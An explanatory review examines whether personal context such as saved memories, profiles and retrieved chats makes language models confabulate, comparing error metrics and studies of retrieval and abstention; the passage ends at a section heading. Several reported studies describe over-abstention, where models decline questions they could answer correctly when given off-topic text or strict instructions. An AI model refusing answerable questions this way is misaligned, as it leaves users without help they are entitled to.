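# Does Personal Context Make Language Models Confabulate More, and How Can It Be Tested?

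## What would it mean for personal context to make a model confabulate more?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The first chat assistants built on these models started every conversation with no information about the user. Most large assistants now give the model personal context, which is text about the user such as facts saved from earlier conversations, a profile, past chats, or the user's own emails and files. Language models also confabulate, meaning they state as fact a specific claim that neither their input nor their reliable knowledge supports. The question is whether personal context makes them do this more often.

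Personal context could make a model confabulate less or more. A model with the user's flight confirmation in its input doesn't need to guess the departure time. But the confirmation may be for someone else's flight, or may leave out the terminal, and a model given a page of relevant-looking detail might make one up.

AI assistants now commonly use personal context. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT can use. Google's Gemini can, with the user's permission, use data from Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search (Sharon, 2026). Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Microsoft's Copilot remembers "key details" from conversations for use in later ones.

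### How text about a user reaches the model

The software that does this work is called a memory system. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of such systems, divides the work into four operations. For example, suppose a diver has mentioned, over several chats, that she photographs with a Sony camera in a Nauticam underwater housing. Months later she asks what she must buy to get automatic flash exposure with "my setup".

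The system first extracts short statements from the old conversations, such as "uses a Sony A1 II" and "owns two kinds of underwater flash". It then updates the store, revising or deleting statements as new ones arrive. If the user sells the camera and says so, the system should delete the old entry. Microsoft describes Copilot as doing this step when it merges related memories and updates outdated details. When the user asks a new question, the system retrieves relevant statements from the store. It adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer.

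Retrieval usually works by similarity. A separate model turns each stored text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system does the same to the question and picks the stored texts whose vectors make the smallest angle with the question's vector. A text can therefore match closely because it shares the question's subject, even if it doesn't contain the answer. For example, "Owns two kinds of underwater flash" is close to the question "which flash did I use in March?" but does not answer it. Also, unless the designers set a minimum score, a search for the five nearest memories returns five, however poor the match.

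Chen and colleagues put the whole process in two lines of notation:

*M = U(E(D))*

*y = A(R(M, q), q)*

Here *D* is the past dialogue, *E* is extraction, *U* is updating, and *M* is the resulting store of memories. Retrieval *R* takes the store and the question *q*, and the assistant *A* uses what is retrieved to write the answer *y*. If *y* is wrong, any of these operations may be at fault, and we can't tell which from a score for *y* alone. The notation leaves out the knowledge *A* has from training. In the diver example, the assistant gets the diver's camera from memory but has to get the list of flash triggers that fit it from training or a web search, and its answer mixes the two in the same sentences.

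Products supply personal context in different ways. Claude can search past chats by retrieval, but an older version of its memory, which Anthropic still offers to Enterprise customers, condenses the user's chats into a summary and adds it to every new standalone conversation. ChatGPT has a background process that goes over many conversations and keeps rewriting what it has stored, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Gemini's model can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but Venkatachary (2026) notes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude, so Google selects and condenses pieces of them, which it calls "context packing". These differences matter for confabulation because a standing summary adds text about the user even when the question has nothing to do with them. Retrieval mostly adds text on the same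 subject as the question, and this could mislead the model when the text is similar to what the question needs but doesn't actually answer it.

### What counts as confabulation

Both "hallucination" and "confabulation" come from psychiatry. According to *Confabulation* (2024), some writers now prefer the second term partly because "hallucination", which means a false perception, suggests that a language model has senses or even consciousness. NIST, the US standards agency, defines confabulation in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) as confidently presented false content, including output that diverges from the input or contradicts what the model wrote earlier.

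Researchers have used the word "confabulation" more narrowly, in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". For example, a model asked the same question about the target of the drug Sotorasib answers KRASG12C on one run, which is right, and KRASG12D on another, which is wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for nearly the opposite case. They vary the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings, and count an error as a confabulation only if no variation produces the right answer or an admission of uncertainty. By that rule, the Sotorasib error is what they call a "semantic illusion" rather than a confabulation, because another run gets it right.

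So a published hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

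Under the definition at the start of this section, a model confabulates when its input doesn't support what it says, so a lucky guess counts as confabulation. If a model has no record of the user's dentist appointment but says it is on Tuesday, it has confabulated even if the appointment is on Tuesday, and a test that marks answers only right or wrong will miss this. A model that faithfully repeats a false memory has not confabulated, because its input supports the answer. Chen and colleagues describe a user who reports that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an earlier dislike. The system stores "dislikes parrots". If the model later repeats this, the system as a whole has produced a falsehood, but the error occurred at extraction, before the model began to answer.

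Three kinds of failure fall under the general worry, and they need different evidence to catch.

A model may invent a detail that is not in the personal context it was given. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warns that Gemini might find hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assume he loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son. A tester can catch this by comparing the claim with the text or pictures the model had.

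A model may attribute a detail about one person to another. In Venkatachary's example, a user has a receipt for heavy metal tickets bought as a birthday present for a brother, and Gemini might then suggest concerts to the user. In Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, a parent asks about a child's ADHD symptoms and, weeks later, gets productivity advice that assumes the parent has attention difficulties. A search for matching words would pass both answers because heavy metal and ADHD are in the record, so the tester has to know which person each detail applies to.

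A model may also answer confidently when information is missing. Venkatachary admits that when a user asks Gemini to summarize last month's activities, it may have records of only a fraction of them. A summary that reads as complete would then be overconfident, even if every item in it were true. To mark it wrong, a tester must know which activities were missing from the input.

Many complaints about memory are not about confabulation. When Gemini plans a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee, the plan may be bad, but the user does like coffee. Stale facts are similar. A chatbot that still plans meals for a marathon runner six months after an injury nobody mentioned is working from what the user told it. The distinction isn't always clear. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah quoted in the Hindustan Times article, had told a chatbot about his divorce,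 and it brought this up when he later complained of a frustrating day at work. The divorce was real, but the chatbot was guessing that it explained his bad day.

### Questions about the world and questions about the user

The claim that personal context increases confabulation means something different for questions about general facts than for questions about the user's own life. The target of Sotorasib, for example, is the same for everyone who asks. But no model could be expected to know from training the number plate of Josh Woodward's minivan, which Gemini found for him in a photograph.

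A model without personal context has a fair chance of answering a question about the world correctly, and the concern is that irrelevant text about the user will make it get wrong a question it would otherwise have got right. Without personal context, a model should respond to a question about the user by saying it doesn't know, because almost any specific answer would be a confabulation. Adding context provides enough information to answer some of these questions and almost enough to answer others, and the concern is that the model will answer both kinds.

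Many everyday requests involve both facts about the user and facts about the world. Woodward also asked Gemini about tyres, and the right size depended on the make of his van, a fact about the user, and on the manufacturer's specification, a fact about the world. Gemini then suggested all-weather tyres, citing family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in his photos. An evaluator would have to check each part of such an answer against a different record, and harm to one part would be weak evidence of harm to the other.

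### The same question with and without the added text

Personal context makes a model confabulate more on a given question if the probability that the model confabulates is higher with the context in its input (*p₁*) than without it (*p₀*). The two conditions are the arms of the experiment, and everything else should be the same in both.

So a high error rate with memory switched on does not show that memory caused the errors. A model that gets 30% of questions wrong with memory might get 30% wrong without it, or 45%. Anecdotes have the same weakness, though less so when they involve facts about the user, since a chatbot with no memory of earlier chats could not have brought up Del Rosario's divorce unprompted.

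The question about the diver's equipment comes from a pair of answers that OpenAI published to show the benefits of memory. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and wrote that the exact part numbers depended on the camera, housing and flash. With memory, it named all three and recommended one trigger by its product code. The second answer is more useful, but it also contains more specific claims that could be false, so a fair comparison has to weigh any extra errors against the extra help. OpenAI's announcement reports gains in carrying useful facts forward, following preferences and staying current, but none of these measures how many claims memory led the model to make up.

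Users can run a rough version of the comparison themselves. Gemini's "Try without personalization" option regenerates a personalized answer without the personal data. A single pair of answers proves little, however, because a model's output can change between runs on the same input, as with Sotorasib. Finished products are also harder to test because memory can be on while the model receives nothing from it. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT does not search the user's history for every response, and the list of sources below an answer may be incomplete. Memory can also change ChatGPT's web searches, so the two answers may draw on different web pages as well as different personal text. Researchers can avoid these product-related problems by writing the context themselves and sending it straight to the model, but the effect they measure may differ from the product's. Both methods require many questions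 and a statistical comparison of the answers with and without personal context.

### Twice as many errors, and a lower error rate

Even a perfectly run comparison can support opposite conclusions about whether context makes a model confabulate more. For example, a model given 1,000 questions without context might answer 200 correctly and 100 wrongly, and abstain on the other 700 by declining to answer or asking for what is missing. With context, it might answer 600 correctly and 200 wrongly, and abstain on 200. Context would then double the number of wrong answers but reduce the share of its answers that are wrong from a third to a quarter.

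| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors per question | Errors per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 200 | 100 | 700 | 10% | 33% |
| With context | 600 | 200 | 200 | 20% | 25% |

Errors per question have doubled, but errors per answer given have fallen by a quarter, so researchers have to state which rate they are reporting.

With *N* questions, *C* correct answers and *W* wrong ones, *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines errors per question as *W/N*, errors per answer given as *W/(C+W)*, and coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, as *(C+W)/N*. Errors per question equals coverage times errors per answer, which is 30% × 33% = 10% without context and 80% × 25% = 20% with it. Each answer is somewhat more reliable with context, but the model gives so many more answers that the total number of false ones rises. Errors per answer is the useful measure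 for someone deciding how far to trust a given answer. Errors per question matters more to a hospital that sends the assistant a fixed number of queries a day and acts on every answer, because context would double the number of false answers it receives.

A third rate divides wrong answers by all replies that were not correct, including abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, uses it to measure how readily a model guesses when it cannot get the answer right. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health assistants, uses much the same fraction. In the example, this rate changes the most of the three, rising from 12.5% (100 out of 800) to 50% (200 out of 400). The term "hallucination rate" can be confusing because *When Should LLMs Abstain?* uses it for errors per question, while *AA-Omniscience* and *MedMemoryBench* use it for this third rate.

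A jump from 12.5% to 50% looks damning, but part of it is an artefact. Imagine that context had done nothing except supply the answers to 400 questions on which the model used to abstain. The totals would then be 600 right, 100 wrong and 300 abstentions. The model has not made one new error, and yet the third rate has doubled, to 100 out of 400, because the easy abstentions have left the denominator. Now let the model also give false answers to 100 of the 300 questions on which it still had been abstaining. That produces the totals in the table. Errors per answer given would have been 14% after the first change and are 25% after the second, so the overall fall from 33% conceals real damage. (Other routes lead to the same totals. At least 100 of the 200 errors with context must be new, and all 200 could be.)

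Abstention can greatly affect such figures. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had the same accuracy, with 38.80% of responses matching the reference description, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67% respectively. By subtraction, Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on less than 3%. If personal context makes a model less inclined to abstain, it could therefore raise the model's hallucination rate without changing its accuracy.

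The imagined route through the table suggests looking for that in the 300 questions that the added text did not help answer. Abstention was the right reply to these questions in both arms, but the model went from abstaining on all of them to answering a third of them falsely. Errors per question doubled and errors per answer fell, but neither measure separates these questions from the rest. A tester who knows in advance which questions the context leaves unanswered can count them separately.

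## Does retrieved text make models answer when they should say they do not know?

Most experiments that count such questions separately use Wikipedia, news or other public documents instead of text about a user. There is more research on retrieval in general than on personal context. Its early results were favorable, as in Shuster and colleagues' 2021 paper, *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. Retrieval still makes answers more accurate with newer models. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models 700 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models scored 24.3% on average when given only the question and 68.5% when also given five passages from the game's wiki.

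The wiki contained the answers to all 700 questions, and the search found the right passage for 91% of them. The effect of retrieval is less clear when the search returns text on the right subject that lacks the answer. Researchers have found that such text can lead a model to answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, but can also lead it to say that the answer is missing when it would otherwise have guessed.

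### Relevant text that lacks the answer

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, imagine someone asking which famous laboratory's Room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is enough to answer the question. A passage explaining that a mistyped address or a deleted page can cause a 404 error is closely related to the question, but it isn't enough because it doesn't name a laboratory.

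The two Google researchers were describing *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper they had written with others, which turns this difference into a definition. A question *Q* with added text *C* has sufficient context if and only if some answer *A′* is plausible given the information in *C*. A plausible answer is one of the right sort, such as a place if the question asks for a birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, so the CERN passage is sufficient even if its story about the room is false. The definition also doesn't use the correct answer, so a rater can apply it to a question that nobody has answered yet.

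A model may combine up to four facts from the text, but it may not add connections of its own. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

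Joren and colleagues needed an automatic rater to label thousands of cases. They labelled 115 difficult pairs of question and text by hand and compared several methods with these labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, did best, agreeing with the human label 93% of the time. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text gave 81% agreement, and this method works only if the tester already has the answer. With a sample of 115, the rater's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%, but that is good enough for comparing large groups of questions.

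They then ran the rater on three standard sets of questions. FreshQA's questions are about facts that change over time, and they come with web pages that people chose by hand. Musique's questions require joining two to four facts, and each comes with 20 snippets. For HotPotQA, the researchers retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question. The text was sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but for only about 45% of those in the other two sets. That is especially low for Musique, because its designers supplied the snippets themselves.

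The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model from Google. A judge model marked every reply as right, wrong or an abstention. The clearest split comes from the hand-labelled questions, 63 with sufficient text and 52 without:

| | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
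|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude gave wrong answers to 2 of the 63 questions with sufficient text and 19 of the 52 with insufficient text. When the text was insufficient, all four models abstained at least half the time, but three of them still gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

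### Did the text cause the wrong answers?

The table has no column for the same questions without any text, and the claim that added text does harm depends on that comparison. Joren and colleagues do report abstention rates with and without retrieved text. Adding the text reduced abstention from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

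These are not clean before-and-after comparisons, because the figures seem to cover different sets of questions. Judging by the layout of the paper's charts, Gemma's 10.2% covers every question in a dataset, while the 66.1% covers only those with insufficient text. The abstention figures seem to have the same problem, because Claude gave too many right answers in each of the three datasets to have abstained on 52% of all its questions. Questions for which a search fails may also simply be harder.

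Difficulty can't account for most of the rise in Gemma's errors, though. The post doesn't name the dataset, but the number fits Musique, where 277 of the 500 sampled questions had insufficient text and 183 wrong answers would give 66.1%. If it is Musique, Gemma got 10.2% of the 500 questions, or 51, wrong without any text. Even if all 51 were among the 277, its error rate on those 277 was about 18% without text, compared with 66.1% with insufficient text.

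The wording of the instructions is a more serious problem. The main prompt with retrieved text instructed models to give an "accurate and concise answer" based only on the search results and didn't mention abstaining. The paper shows only one prompt without retrieved text, for the smaller Llama and Mistral models, and it includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. The matching prompt with retrieved text omits that instruction, which may account for some of the drop in abstention.

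Wrong answers sometimes fell with retrieved text. Mistral 7B's abstentions on Musique fell from 29.8% to 11.8%, but its right answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%, so its wrong answers fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotPotQA, its wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%.

A better design gives a model the same questions in every condition. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) does this by pairing each of 1,000 questions with four kinds of text, one per condition: text that supports the answer, text that supports it less strongly, text that lacks it, and text that contains a wrong answer.

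### Why insufficient text can still help

Making the model abstain whenever the text is insufficient would throw away many right answers. On the three large datasets in Joren and colleagues' tests, the stronger models answered roughly 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient text.

Some of these successes are lucky guesses, which are still confabulations. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases the model already knew the answer. But sometimes the text supplies part of the answer and the model's own knowledge supplies the rest. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so a model that knew the sitcom could answer. The diver's question about flash triggers is similar,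 because the camera is in memory and the list of compatible parts is elsewhere.

Joren and colleagues therefore treat sufficiency as one clue among others, in a method they call selective generation. The model writes an answer and estimates the probability *p* that it is right. (For the large commercial models, they ask for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each. For open models, they sample 20 answers and have the model judge them repeatedly.) A separate, smaller model reads the question and the text and outputs *s*, which is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. A logistic regression then combines the two:

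*P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bp + cs))*

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* come from questions with known answers. The system gives the answer if *P(right)* reaches a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise. A hospital can set a high threshold and accept more abstentions, while a low one may suit a brainstorming tool. The check runs separately from the answering model, so it can't make that model's answers worse.

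At a given coverage, using both sufficiency and the model's own estimate made the answers more accurate than using the estimate alone. The gain was over 10% for Gemma on HotPotQA at the most cautious settings and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. Gemma had no gain on Musique, where the weight on sufficiency was zero. It got so few of those questions right that its own estimate was already enough to identify most of the errors.

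Retraining the model worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, 400 of which had "I don't know" in place of the answer. The fine-tuned model abstained on about 2% of Musique questions, down from 11.8%, and answered about 75% wrongly. Other training methods do make models abstain, but the models can then abstain on answerable questions too. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model that its developers had trained to abstain. It correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

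*Sufficient Context* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, but all the models it tested date from 2024. Its error rates may not describe current assistants, though its definition will remain useful after those models are replaced.

### What search did to questions with no answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested somewhat newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and the open models Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B. They assembled 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. Some of the unanswerable ones are about something nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers matched these with answerable questions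 of similar subject and length, such as how many cubs a tiger has, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by style.

Nine models answered everything twice, once unaided and once with a search tool that they could use up to ten times per question on a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The averages were:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right answers | 55.5% | 68.8% |
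| Unanswerable questions: abstentions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| – nobody knows the answer | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| – false premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| – missing detail | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Xie and colleagues describe this as a 24.0% gain in accuracy and a 12.8% loss in abstention, both relative changes. Search raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and lowered abstention by 7.0, so on a test with equal numbers of each kind of question, the models did better overall with search than without it.

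One very small model, Hermes3-3B, also accounts for most of the loss. Its abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. The direction is fairly consistent, since seven of those eight went down, but 2.5 points is a small drop, and the judge model's verdicts matched human ones only 84% of the time. Search does seem to make models abstain less often, though the effect was slight for most of these models.

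When the researchers raised o4-mini's search limit from zero to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at around seven searches, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones kept falling. Searching the open web led to slightly more correct answers than searching Wikipedia, but fewer abstentions (46.5% against 50.2% for the six models tested with both).

Abstention also varied with what the search returned. A judge model sorted passages for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there wasn't one. Models abstained 16–20% of the time when every passage seemed to support an answer, and 89–99% of the time when every passage suggested there wasn't one. Passages of the second kind made up 13–22% of what the search returned, presumably because people write more about what they know than about what they don't. These figures don't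 prove that the passages caused the difference in abstention, because the groups contain different questions. For example, a silly premise may attract debunking pages and also be easy to spot without them.

Earlier conversation also affected abstention. Xie and colleagues put the same final question to GPT-4o-mini at the end of conversations of up to nine turns. The model became less likely to abstain on that question when the earlier ones were answerable, while its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly when they were unanswerable.

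The remedies tested on six of the models took little effort and worked fairly well. Telling the models that they could abstain raised the abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Showing them examples of good abstentions resulted in 63.4% abstention and 69.6% accuracy. Asking them to judge first whether the question could be answered resulted in 61.5% abstention and 69.9% accuracy. Adding ten invented documents per question, each indicating that the question had no answer, raised abstention only to 53.8%, perhaps because the search ranked the documents too low.

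Giving these six models search lowered their abstention rate by about two points, and adding a few lines of instruction then raised it by ten or more. The instructions therefore had several times as large an effect as the retrieved text, which is another reason to worry about experiments that change both at once.

### When retrieved text makes models more cautious

Other tests point in the opposite direction. Thakur and colleagues wrote 300 unanswerable questions about things that appeared on the Minecraft wiki only after 31 March 2025, and let the models search a copy of the wiki from before that date. The answers were not in that copy, and the researchers checked that the models were unlikely to have learned them in training.

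One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides, and the correct answer is 4. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 without retrieval but abstained when given old wiki pages that listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Correct abstention across the 27 models rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with it. Thirteen of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 40 set-ups, and the increase was statistically significant in 38 of them.

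Further retrieval undid some of this. When models could ask for up to two more rounds of passages, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Correct abstention also fell for all 12 models they tested when the researchers tried to improve the search by adding query rewriting and a second model to reorder the results by relevance.

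Retrieval made these models more cautious and Xie and colleagues' models less cautious partly because they started from different abstention rates. Without retrieval, models abstained on 17% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions and 55% of those in *Over-Searching*. In the 2024 tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of the FreshQA questions, so its rate could only fall. The kind of gap probably matters too. A model can see that copper is missing from a list of four armours, but an article about one Georgia gives no hint that the user might have meant the other.

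Instructions can also make models far too cautious. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the supplied text. When given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any text or that instruction. *MuninAI* (2026), a report on a research assistant that laboratories can run themselves, describes a similar effect. Two Qwen models' abstention rates rose from 22.6% to 74.9% and from 4.0% to 49.8% when they received a fixed set of five retrieved abstracts. If the abstracts lacked the answer, the models treated the information as unavailable and declined to answer. This was over-abstention, because the models had answered some of those questions correctly without the abstracts.

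### When stored experience helps

An AI agent, a model that works through a task in steps with tools such as a search engine, can also keep notes on how earlier tasks went. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, tested whether such notes help an agent recognise unanswerable questions. The notes contain no facts about a user. A typical note is a tip to use a more specific search query, or a numbered procedure that worked last time.

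Each agent built up its notes from 200 practice questions and then faced 400 new ones, half of them unanswerable, with at most two notes in its input for each question. The researchers compared four published memory methods with no memory at all and with a fixed hint that people had written about handling unanswerable questions. They also wrote notes in several formats of their own, and a format they call a workflow, a short titled procedure taken from a success, did best with one of the two models. On a crowdsourced set of questions called KUQ, the results were:

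| | DeepSeek-V3.2: acceptable replies to unanswerable questions | DeepSeek-V3.2: accuracy on answerable questions | Qwen3-235B: acceptable replies to unanswerable questions | Qwen3-235B: accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19.5% | 51.0% | 20.2% | 51.3% |
| Four published methods (range) | 24–39% | 49–52% | 14–31% | 46–51% |
| Workflow notes | 60.8% | 50.2% | 30.8% | 50.2% |
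| Fixed human hint | 60.7% | 44.7% | 60.8% | 46.0% |

A reply counts as acceptable if it declines or asks for clarification. Over this set and a second one, the published methods raised the share of acceptable replies by an average of 11.3 points for DeepSeek and 2.9 points for Qwen, and lowered accuracy by a little over 2 points for both. The workflow notes did much better with DeepSeek, matching the human hint with almost no loss of accuracy, but with Qwen they produced only half the hint's improvement.

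The notes helped mostly by advising the agent on how to decide. An agent given its notes and the searches it had made without them usually did better than one given only the searches that the notes had inspired. The advice was also narrow, since notes from KUQ lowered the overall score on the second set in seven of eight cases. Combining the human hint with notes from one of the published methods made DeepSeek too cautious. It gave acceptable replies to 87.5% of the unanswerable KUQ questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 38.0%.

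In a chat assistant, the closest equivalent to these notes would be a saved instruction such as "ask me before guessing". A saved fact, such as the make of the user's camera, doesn't tell the model how to behave, so the study is weak evidence that ordinary user memories would make a model more careful.

### From public documents to personal text

Some of these findings should carry over to personal context. Memory systems use the same kind of similarity search, so they will return near misses from a user's history, as other retrieval systems do from a wiki, and a tester can sort the results by whether they are sufficient to answer the question. Sorting is harder with personal text, because a receipt for heavy metal tickets can seem sufficient to show that the user likes heavy metal when the tickets were a present. The effect of instructions is also likely to carry over, since an assistant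 receives its instructions and memories in the same input.

The rates will not carry over to personal context, mainly because the baseline is different. The Minecraft result depends on models that guess freely when they have no text. A model with no personal context should always abstain when someone asks when their dentist appointment is. If it does, any change in abstention after retrieval must be a decrease, as it was for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many of the resulting answers would be welcome because the calendar contains the appointment, but answering would be harmful when the calendar contains only last year's appointment.

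Personal context can also change which questions are answerable. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous if the model knows nothing about the user, because Georgia could be the country or the US state. A profile saying that the user lives in Tbilisi arguably resolves the ambiguity. A profile that mentions only a holiday in Atlanta suggests the state but doesn't settle the question. A tester would therefore have to label whether each question is answerable separately for each user, which none of these studies had to do.

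These experiments also provide little evidence about standing summaries, the kind of memory that sits in the input whatever the user asks. Nearly all the text in them came from a search for the question at hand, and the off-topic passages in *In RAG We Trust?* came with an instruction to use nothing else. The closest thing to text about a user is in the Minecraft test, where each question began with a sentence or so about what the player was doing, such as riding a horse across the plains towards a fence. When Thakur and colleagues removed these openings, all ten models they tried correctly abstained more often. But the openings had been part of the search query as well as the model's input, so the harm could have come from the openings themselves or from the familiar passages they retrieved, such as those about horses.

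## Does information about the user distort answers to questions that are not about the user?

In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models far more text about a user than the Minecraft test did, drawn from about 100 chat sessions per user, and asked them about general facts. Three small models given extracts retrieved from the chats answered only 8.8%, 40.4% and 30.0% of the questions correctly.

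Those scores don't show how much harm the chats did, because the main results don't include scores for the same models without the chats. Researchers who made that comparison mostly studied a narrower problem, in which the user has already stated a wrong answer. Memories of such answers change what models state as fact, lowering accuracy by about two percentage points for GPT-5.2 on science questions and by up to 23 points for a small model on common misconceptions.

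### Factual questions that resemble the user's chats

Sun and colleagues define the problem by comparing two answers. Let *x* be a question, *u* the text about the user, *a* the answer that the model considers most probable, and *g* the correct answer. Personalization has caused a hallucination if

*a(x) = g* and *a(x, u) ≠ g*

so the model must be right without the text and wrong with it.

The PFQABench test takes its 500 users and their chats from LongMemEval, an existing test of chat memory. Each user's chat history is about 115,000 tokens long. The factual questions come from HotPotQA and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and most require combining several facts from Wikipedia.

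The researchers wanted questions that resembled a user's chats but that the chats couldn't answer. They turned every chat session and every factual question into a vector and found the ten questions closest to each session. They scored each candidate by averaging how often it appeared in these lists of ten across the user's sessions and how close it came to any one session. For each user, they picked one of the 100 highest-scoring candidates. For example, a user who had talked about old films might get a question about where the director of one of those films was born.

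Each user also got a personal question that did need the chats. Half of the questions served to train a remedy, which left 250 factual and 250 personal questions for the test. The models received the history in one of four forms, and a judge model marked each answer right or wrong. Accuracy on the factual questions was:

| Form of personal context | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
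| Retrieved chats | 8.8% | 40.4% | 30.0% |
| Profile summary plus a chat | 17.2% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Chats plus an analysis of how the user differs from others | 12.0% | 33.6% | 36.8% |
| Summary updated chat by chat | 17.6% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

No form was consistently best or worst. Retrieved chats gave Llama its lowest score and Qwen2.5 7B its highest. The 8.8% score is also unstable, since Sun and colleagues report a spread of 8.2 points around it, more than twice the spread of any other score in the table.

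### What the scores leave out

If a model answers a share *b* of the questions correctly without history and *f* with it, history turned at least *b − f* of the answers from right to wrong. The table gives only *f*, which is 40.4% for Qwen2.5 7B with retrieved chats. If the model would have scored 80% without the chats, they turned at least 39.6% of the answers from right to wrong, but if it would have scored 40%, they may have turned none.

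The instructions are another problem. The prompt for retrieved chats tells the model to "answer the question based on the relevant chat history", and the other three have similar wording, but the researchers chose factual questions that the history was not supposed to answer. A model that follows the instruction can either say that the chats don't contain the answer or confabulate one from something in them, which the instruction would have encouraged. A product that supplies the same chats as optional background might get much better answers.

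The scoring doesn't separate false claims from abstentions. The judge marks a response correct only if it contains the right answer or the steps that lead to it, so "your chat history doesn't mention this" counts as wrong. *In RAG We Trust?* found that a model told to use only the supplied text abstained every time it received off-topic passages. Llama's 8.8% could therefore come mostly from false claims or mostly from abstentions. Either would make the assistant less useful, but only false claims would show that it had become less truthful.

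Sun and colleagues also varied the share of each user's history available in the retrieval set-up. For all three models, factual accuracy fell as the share rose. This is better evidence that the chats matter, because the instruction to use them presumably stayed the same. It still doesn't separate false answers from abstentions. It also doesn't show that the text had to be about the user to lower accuracy, because they didn't test adding the same amount of unrelated text.

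### Students taught by a personalized model

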